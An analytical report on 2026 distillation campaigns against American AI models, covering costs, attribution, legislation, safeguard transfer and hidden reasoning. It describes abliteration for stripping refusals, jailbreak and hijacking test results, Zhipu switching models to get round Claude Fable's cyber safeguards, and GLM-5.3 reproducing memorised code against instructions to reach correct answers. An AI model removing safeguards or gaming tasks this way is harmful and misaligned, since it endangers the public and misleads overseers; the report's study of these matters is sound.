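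According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed its answers off as their own, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The customers did not know that an American company was receiving their data, which included working passwords for a Russian government database and footage from surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data, but did not serve Claude's answers to those users.

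Some companies could get Claude's outputs without querying it themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax used a shell company to run its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, presumably so that MiniMax could collect the conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that the sale of logged conversations may be the hardest channel to close, because the developer sees only ordinary people asking ordinary questions.

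Closing the resellers' accounts protects Anthropic's sales and also shuts out other people the company wants to keep out, because they use the same networks as distillers. One reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, and one of them used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Another network supplied the operators of over 20 fake dating apps, whose AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

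The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the name Zhipu uses abroad. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also described distillation as the "critical core" of how the companies developed models. The agencies urged American developers to watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share intelligence with each other, and to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

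### What a campaign costs

Anthropic has not published how many tokens the exchanges contained, so any cost estimate depends on an assumed token count. The table below prices Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at the list price of the models it targeted, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Both cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

| Assumed kind of exchange | Tokens sent | Tokens returned | Cost of one | Cost of 151 million |
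|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question and answer | 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.03 | $4.5 million |
| Hard question with written reasoning | 2,000 | 6,000 | $0.16 | $24 million |
| One step in a long programming task | 40,000 | 2,000 | $0.25 | $38 million |

The last figure falls to about $14 million if 90% of what Alibaba sent repeated earlier text, because Anthropic charges much less for repeated text. Alibaba probably paid less than list price in any case. The US agencies describe bulk purchases of premium subscriptions that whole teams shared, and Anthropic describes stolen cards and API keys.

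The conclusion that the data from Alibaba's three-month campaign was cheap does not depend much on the assumptions. Anthropic's training, research and own use of Claude cost roughly $3 billion every three months in the first half of 2026, and even the highest estimate for the campaign is 1.3 per cent of that. For the campaign to cost $3 billion, each exchange would have needed nearly 800,000 tokens of output, about as much text as several long novels.

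The campaign gave Alibaba material for the later stages of training that would have cost much more to produce by experiment. Alibaba still had to pay for a base model, chips and researchers, so $38 million was not the full cost of a frontier model. The savings on research give a company in Alibaba's position a strong incentive to distill, and the price of the answers does little to deter it.

The same arithmetic weakens the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o when DeepSeek was training V3, so ten billion tokens would have added only $100,000. The figure leaves out much larger costs, above all DeepSeek's own earlier research and experiments, which the company said it had excluded, and whatever OpenAI spent on creating the teacher model.

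### Counts, attribution and dates

The counts come from Anthropic's own logs, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them. They also measure traffic rather than training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges it forwarded, but perhaps not all of them. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Readers who treat all 151 million exchanges as training data may therefore overestimate how much the student models learned.

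Attribution is also difficult because the distillers used resellers to hide their identities. Anthropic explained its reasoning best in February. It matched network addresses and details in the requests, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It also found that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax's requests matched its public release schedule. Other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. This is good evidence that the companies' employees were involved, but weaker evidence for the exact totals, because some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic had to decide which requests belonged to whom.

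Some evidence comes from the Chinese side. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show, without relying on an American company's word, that Chinese researchers openly trained models on the output of American ones. They don't prove fraud or anything like 151 million exchanges.

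The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI has a problem with its dates. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out later:

- Claude 3.7, in February 2025
- the preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, in spring 2025
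- Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025
- Grok 4, in July 2025
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, in August 2025
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025

None of these can have helped to train the original R1 or V3. The agencies may have meant the whole model families, since DeepSeek kept releasing new versions under the same names, including an updated R1 in May 2025 and V3.2 at the end of that year. Even so, either the stated period or the list is wrong, because three of the models did not exist in mid-2025.

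The advisory has smaller oddities too. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away under a licence with few restrictions. The agencies also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. In the same month, Anthropic mentioned only one distillation case involving a model of that class, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. The agencies may know things that Anthropic does not. Still, the advisory is poor evidence of which models were trained on which others' outputs, and it adds less to Anthropic's account than the three agencies named on its cover would suggest.

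### How much the students gained

American and Chinese insiders disagree about how much distillation contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. No outsider has quantified its contribution. After the April memorandum, Just Security noted that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one company. Anthropic's September figures show more about the scale of the campaigns, but not how much worse Qwen or Kimi would have been without Claude.

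A controlled experiment that DeepSeek ran in 2025, with its own R1 as the teacher, gives some idea of what distillation can achieve. DeepSeek trained one copy of a small Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. On a hard American school mathematics competition, the reinforcement learning copy solved 47 per cent of the problems, while the distilled copy solved 72.6 per cent, close to R1's 79.8 per cent. Alibaba's campaign generated about 800,000 exchanges every half day.

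*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports a less impressive result from an older experiment. Human raters liked the output of open models trained on ChatGPT's answers, but the models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. These student models were weak base models and were not trained on long reasoning, so the finding may not carry over to Alibaba or Moonshot, which start from strong models of their own. Neither experiment tested a student model close to the frontier, which is the case in dispute.

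Better defences may now be testing how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Z.AI planned to release a large new model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. An unnamed source told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). In the same week, however, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing one, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times its size. One anonymous account of one delay is thin evidence, and new American limits on computing power make the effect of the safeguards harder to isolate.

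In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, plausibly argues that measures against distillation mostly affect post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves an existing model for particular tasks. He says they therefore delay the smaller releases between flagships, while flagship models need a large new round of basic training, for which computing power matters more. If he is right, distillation helps a developer stay close behind the leaders but doesn't replace the resources it needs to catch up.

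### The answers from China

Moonshot denies that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA. In the exchange with reviewers for the 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers said that the model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model would have contained some text written by AI. Their denial covers only R1 and only reasoning examples, not DeepSeek's conduct in 2026.

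The Chinese government defends distillation more than it defends the companies that use it. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official, but made no concrete commitments. In September, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Beijing encourages distillation in its industrial policy, though the documents Reuters reviewed contain no instruction to distil American models. Chinese developers seem unsure where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, since some have asked the industry ministry.

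### The charge of hypocrisy

Many writers consider it hypocritical for American developers to object when others train on their models' output without permission. The developers trained those models on books, news articles and websites, mostly without asking the people who wrote them. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, as AI companies have long argued.

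The companies can reply that a Chinese competitor did more than read public material. It signed up under false names, broke a contract and in some cases used stolen cards, all to build a direct substitute for their product. This reply is strong on the fraud but weaker on the contract, because many websites also forbid automated copying in their terms and AI companies have copied them anyway. Authors make a similar complaint about substitution, saying that the companies' models compete with their work.

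Developers have little claim to their models' outputs as property under American law, because text that a machine writes without a human author gets no copyright. They have to rely mostly on their contracts with customers and on laws against fraud and the theft of trade secrets. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology think tank, doubts that existing laws are enough against coordinated campaigns with links to a foreign state. The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that distillation is itself theft. It doesn't weaken the complaint about fake accounts, and it has no bearing on whether a distilled model is dangerous, which depends on whether the model keeps the original's safeguards.

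### Disclosure and lobbying

Anthropic's disclosures also serve its political aims. The company supports limits on chip exports to China, and critics cite good Chinese models as proof that the limits don't work. In its February post, Anthropic argued that the progress of these Chinese companies depended in significant part on American models, and that distillation therefore "reinforce[s] the rationale for export controls". Attributing Chinese progress to distillation is convenient for a company that supports the controls, and for any developer that has to explain to investors why cheaper rivals are so close behind.

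Anthropic's counts may be accurate even though it has an interest in the conclusion. It also had reasons to keep quiet, since it was admitting that its defences had let through over 151 million exchanges from a single company in three months. But its interest does affect what it chooses to publish. Anthropic gives totals of exchanges, which sound enormous, but not the number of tokens or the measured gain to the student model, which would be more useful for judging the harm. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, observed that beliefs about distillation campaigns shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

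Government reports can make the companies' claims seem somewhat better supported than they are. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report whose third finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had classified briefings, but they also consulted frontier AI developers, so their finding is not fully independent of the companies making the accusations.

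### The bills in Congress

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The government would have 180 days to determine who had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied the fake accounts they used, and would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add these companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to, which leaves room to bargain.

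The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost the government about $35 million through 2031. The effects on American companies could be larger. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using them. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. This matters for safety because a researcher testing a model for dangerous behaviour may, like someone distilling it, send thousands of similar questions from several accounts.

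The assessment may be the most valuable part for the public. The government would have to examine how the companies used distillation and report to Congress every year, and until someone does that, the debate will depend on what the accusers choose to disclose.

Two other proposals deal with defence. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted an amendment on collaboration against AI security risks to the annual defence bill. Its text in the Congressional Record uses definitions from the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. The Senate set the amendment aside at that point without a vote. The AI Cyber Defense Act was introduced in the House on 22 October. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, it would have NIST, the government's standards institute, work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards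 for stopping them. An agreed definition would be useful in itself, because the same request can come from a distiller, a safety researcher or an ordinary software company.

The administration could put companies on the Entity List without a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that such listings and sanctions would be "on the table", but by mid-October the government had listed nobody over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill. Any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

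## Whether copied models keep the original's safeguards

American developers say that stopping distillation protects the public as well as their sales, because a copied model lacks the original's safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that such models were "unlikely to retain" Claude's protections. By September, it was writing without qualification that the protections "do not transfer". Neither post includes a test of how often a distilled model refuses dangerous requests. The claim also covers several kinds of safeguard, which a copied model can lack for different reasons.

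### How safeguards get lost

A company that distils Claude to make its own model better at programming has no use for refusals, since they contain no code to learn from. Its engineers can delete most refusals with a simple word search, and they have little reason to ask Claude the dangerous questions that would produce them. If the training data contains no questions about nerve agents, training on it doesn't directly push the company's model towards refusing such questions or towards answering them. The model's response then depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data, but doesn't say which answers Zhipu removed.

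Some of the strongest protections are outside the model. These include account checks and classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A copy trained on the model's answers includes neither. Suppose the original model refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests by itself and a classifier stops 95 per cent of the rest, so that 0.5 per cent get an answer. A perfect copy without the classifier would refuse as often as the original model does by itself, but it would answer 10 per cent of dangerous requests, twenty times as many. The copy's developer can build its own classifier, but that would only screen requests that pass through the developer's servers.

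Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove whatever refusals it has. The best-known method, abliteration, relies on a discovery that Arditi and colleagues (2024) described in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. While a model processes a request, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, r, is the direction in which the state moves when the model is about to refuse. They then removed that direction everywhere:

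h′ = h − (r · h) r.

This technique sharply reduced refusals in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and had little effect on their other abilities. It requires two sets of example requests and access to the model's internals, but no retraining. Customers of a closed model cannot use it because they lack that access.

Learning general reasoning from the original can also give the student dangerous abilities, which is a separate concern from the loss of protections. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help people reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects, but it does not describe the research design or give any numbers. The finding is plausible, since a model that has learned to plan, check its work and fix mistakes in ordinary software can use the same skills to attack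 software. But any good training in reasoning might have the same effect. To show that distillation adds to the danger, researchers would have to train a second copy of the student on an equal amount of mathematics and programming data from elsewhere and find that it gained less dangerous capability.

### Experiments on what a student inherits

Training a model on another model's answers can weaken its refusals even when the answers are harmless, but the cause seems to be further training without safety examples, whoever wrote the answers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta had trained to refuse such requests, before and after further training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, raised the share of answers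 that a GPT-4 judge rated most harmful from 0.3 per cent to about 16 per cent. Training it instead on Dolly, a similar collection with answers written by people, raised the share slightly more.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a student model closer to current practice. DeepSeek had trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the R1 examples described in the previous section, and the result was less safe than the Llama model it started from. R1 could itself easily be prompted to give harmful answers, so the student may have picked up unsafe behavior from R1 as well as lost some of the effects of its earlier training.

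A student model can also pick up traits that no reader could find in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write thousands of number sequences. They kept only the plain lists of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on them. Asked for its favourite animal, this student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

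They repeated the experiment with a more harmful trait. The teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that gave malicious answers to all sorts of questions after being trained on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the students' training data. The students still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

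The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' proof suggests why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the untrained student by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by about ηJᵀJΔ. How far this moves the student in the teacher's direction is given by

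Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The proof expresses the student's movement towards the teacher as a square, which cannot be negative, so the student moves closer or stays where it is, whatever the training questions were about. The proof only applies if both models start from the same parameters. Chinese developers that train their own base models don't share Claude's starting point, so hidden signals in Claude's answers are unlikely to pass on its traits, good or bad. The risk is greater when a developer distils its own models, because they may share a starting point.

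Good behaviour that is visible in the text can pass between unrelated models, which supports the opposing view that a student may become safer by imitating a careful teacher. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies to dangerous requests and mixed them into the training data of open models. A few hundred replies, about 3 per cent of the data, made the models substantially safer. Alibaba could have collected that many refusals from Claude in well under a minute at the peak of its campaign. Adding too many safe replies, however, made the models begin to refuse harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous.

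Those researchers deliberately included refusals in the data. Imitation can therefore teach a model restraint, but a commercial distiller can choose to copy the kind that suits the company, as DeepSeek did when it collected Claude's inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has evaluated several models from the accused companies. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

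In 2025, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models on its own servers and attacked them with public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and similar requests in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. The American models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight like DeepSeek's, so an open-weight model can resist such prompts if its developer trains it to.

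TechRepublic reports that CAISI found the DeepSeek models censored answers to politically sensitive questions even when run without DeepSeek's own filters. DeepSeek had evidently trained the models to avoid some subjects, yet they would still help with malware.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, did much better. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious cyber requests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It also withstood all the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while it works.

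GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the user phrased the request. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), because nothing in the requests was openly malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on, as ordinary customers get them, but tested GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights. The comparison reflects what a criminal could use, but it doesn't separate the effect of training from that of outside filters. CAISI also did not test an abliterated version of GLM-5.2, so its results understate how easily someone with the weights could misuse the model.

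OpenAI and Anthropic have accused both DeepSeek and Zhipu of distillation or something close to it, yet DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models responded very differently to jailbreaks. The evaluations were about ten months apart, and the evidence does not show how much output from American models went into each one. Even so, it is hard to explain by distillation alone why one model nearly always complied and the other mostly refused. Much of the difference probably comes from the safety training each company gave its models.

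In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly less capable at cyber work than the most recent frontier models. That limits the harm K3 could do if someone removed its refusals, but the assessment measured only capabilities, so it does not show whether K3 inherited any refusals from Claude.

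### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a suspected copy with dangerous abilities. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to post-training. Post-training is the stage at which a developer can most easily use another model's answers.

Anthropic says that Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. It also says that in ten days of June, Zhipu sent 770,609 exchanges through a program that had Claude clean up reasoning captured earlier. Before Anthropic made these claims, researchers at the software company Graphistry had suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was an illegal distillation of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The researchers did not prove it, and Zhipu did not respond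 to Axios. Anthropic doesn't say which of Zhipu's releases the June data helped to train.

Before it released GLM-5.3, Zhipu targeted cyber skills directly. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to find hidden text. They had the top model from another American developer, which Anthropic does not name, solve the challenges, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

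Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's cyber safeguards made the attempt fail, so Zhipu's employees moved to Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and the other company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Fable's safeguards were meant to stop hackers, but they also kept a competitor from copying the skill from Fable, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to maintain them. However, the campaign continued on the other two models.

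Zhipu calls GLM-5.3's cyber capability "emergent" in the model card and says it grew faster than expected. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. That training and the capture-the-flag campaign make GLM-5.3 a poor example of general reasoning carrying over into a field that the data barely cover.

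CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. The US government estimated that the model was around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry estimates a somewhat wider gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis for Epoch AI.

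Anthropic's own tests suggest a smaller gap on some tasks. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in four, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. GLM-5.3 could therefore complete tasks that Opus 4.6, one of the two American models Zhipu had used, could not. That ability may have come from the other American model, Zhipu's own training, or both.

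GLM-5.3's safeguards were much weaker than its abilities. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent steps. It refused none and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and chose the techniques. However, Irregular's result also suggests weak safeguards, as does CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits.

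Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer after being told not to, a problem that refusal tests would miss. Irregular warned that developers who reward correct answers without checking how a model reached them may reinforce this behaviour. Developers could train a model this way with or without a teacher model, so the test gives no evidence that distillation caused the behaviour.

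Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model with vetted security partners, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it added safeguards against malicious requests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Zhipu then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets almost anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals by editing its weights, and that it could still do most of its normal work.

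### Distillation, open release and the second developer's choices

Anthropic's claim is correct for the original developer's account checks and classifiers, which distillation never copies. It is too strong for refusals, which a student model can learn if the second developer keeps them in the training data or adds its own. Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 to refuse openly malicious requests, or at least preserved that behaviour, but it did not make the model refuse to build exploits, and that was mostly Zhipu's choice.

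Open release makes the loss of safeguards permanent, because Zhipu cannot correct a mistake in them once others hold the weights. This would be true even if Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 without any of Claude's answers. Open release also helps defenders, who can use the model's skills to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Distillation therefore adds danger mainly by making abilities available sooner. If it brought GLM-5.3's abilities forward by six months, preventing it would have given defenders six more months to fix their software before anyone could download those abilities. If Zhipu would have developed them on its own two weeks later, prevention would have given defenders only those two weeks. No outsider has measured which case is closer to the truth. Defenders already have little time. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months,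 down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

A developer has a commercial reason to block distillation whether or not the copy would have good safeguards, because it can lose as many sales either way. Blocking distillation improves public safety mainly when the blocked company would have safeguarded its model poorly or published the weights. Huizenga's bill matches the commercial interest more than the safety one, because it would identify companies by how they obtained American capabilities, regardless of how well they safeguard the models they build with them.

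## Hiding the model's reasoning from customers

Distillers want a model's reasoning even more than its answers, so an obvious defence for developers is to sell the answers and hide the reasoning. OpenAI did this from the start with o1, which it trained to reason at length before answering and released in preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), lists user experience, competitive advantage and "the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring" as factors in the decision not to show the raw text. OpenAI also didn't want customers to see reasoning that it had not trained to follow its rules.

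ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary of the reasoning. Developers using the API got no summary, though they paid for every reasoning token, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum. OpenAI did print o1-preview's reasoning on several difficult problems in its announcement, so it was evidently willing to publish samples but not to supply the text in bulk.

### What the reasoning is worth to a rival

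If a mathematics problem has the answer 204, a student model that sees only the answer has one number to imitate. The reasoning may run to thousands of tokens and include the choice of method, a false start and the check that caught a mistake. Write z for the reasoning, x for the question and y for the answer. The student's chance of giving the right answer is

p_S(y | x) = Σ_z p_S(z | x) · p_S(y | x, z),

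a sum over every line of reasoning it might write. The answer alone doesn't tell the student which lines of reasoning work, so it has to find them by trial. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, its developer pays for about 1,000 attempts to get one good example. A transcript of the teacher's reasoning supplies a good example at once. Moonshot evidently saw the value of this, since in a later phase of its first known campaign it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, as Anthropic reported in February 2026.

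OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes an internal study of how much a teacher model's raw reasoning adds to distillation. OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained student model on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that customers normally see.

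After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* explains that a further round used reinforcement learning. After that round, the same student did better only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other student did better when less was available, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

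OpenAI concluded that hiding a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills, but its result suggests that the protection is partial. A rival that can run its own reinforcement learning, as the larger Chinese developers can, may recover much of what it loses by seeing only summaries. The remaining advantage of seeing the full reasoning could still matter, because someone attacking a well-defended system would probably let the model use as much computing power as it needs.

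Hiding the reasoning also doesn't prevent uses of the model that don't require it. Most distillation uses a model to process and refine data the distiller already has, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. When the model is used as a grader, its scores are just as useful without the reasoning behind them.

### From summaries to sealed reasoning

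Other developers were more open than OpenAI at first. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then began to summarise longer reasoning with Claude 4 in May. Google showed Gemini's reasoning and later hid it, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. DeepSeek's R1 briefly put pressure on developers to show more, because anyone could read all of its reasoning. OpenAI made its summaries more detailed within weeks of R1's release.

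Even if customers see only a summary, their computers may still store the model's full reasoning in encrypted form. A model typically has no memory between API requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation back each time. If the model has paused to run a program or search a database, it needs its earlier reasoning to continue. Developers therefore encrypt that reasoning and send it to the customer's software, which stores and returns it but cannot read it. Anthropic calls these encrypted pieces thinking blocks. Distillers have tried various ways to get models to reveal protected reasoning in readable form.

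In late summer 2026, Anthropic began restricting when a model may open a sealed block, a feature it calls preserved thinking. The table lists the conditions.

| What must match | Condition for using the block | Where Anthropic applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The instructions, tools and messages before the block are unchanged | Fable 5.1 for accounts opened since 31 August 2026; Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for all accounts |
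| Model | The model that wrote the block, or a newer one, is reading it | Blocks from Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Account | The account that created the block, or a linked one, is sending it | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |

If the conversation has been changed, the whole request fails with an error by default. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer can instead choose to have the block and every later one dropped without charge. The second condition matters because older models have weaker defences, and a distiller could otherwise take a new model's reasoning to one of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, a block that reaches an older model is dropped.

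The third condition stops distillers from moving stored transcripts to new accounts after a ban. It also protects ordinary customers. Anthropic points out that reasoning can contain private information, which a customer might otherwise expose by sharing or leaking a transcript. OpenAI had a similar problem and closed a route that could have exposed another user's encrypted reasoning. Its GPT-6.2 models, announced on 17 November, also tie reasoning to the conversation it came from and keep older models from reading it. The two competitors arrived at nearly the same design within three months.

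These protections also inconvenience legitimate customers. A program may shorten a long conversation to save money, or update its instructions halfway through, for reasons unrelated to distillation. Anthropic tells customers in its *Release notes* to check for such edits before switching to Fable 5.2. When the account condition removes a block, the request continues, but the next answer may take longer and use more tokens.

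### Classifiers, charges and the October results

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published its first estimate of how well these measures work. The number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic credited preserved thinking, faster account bans and a two-stage classifier that screens for attempts to extract reasoning. It described this system as about as robust as the one that keeps Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

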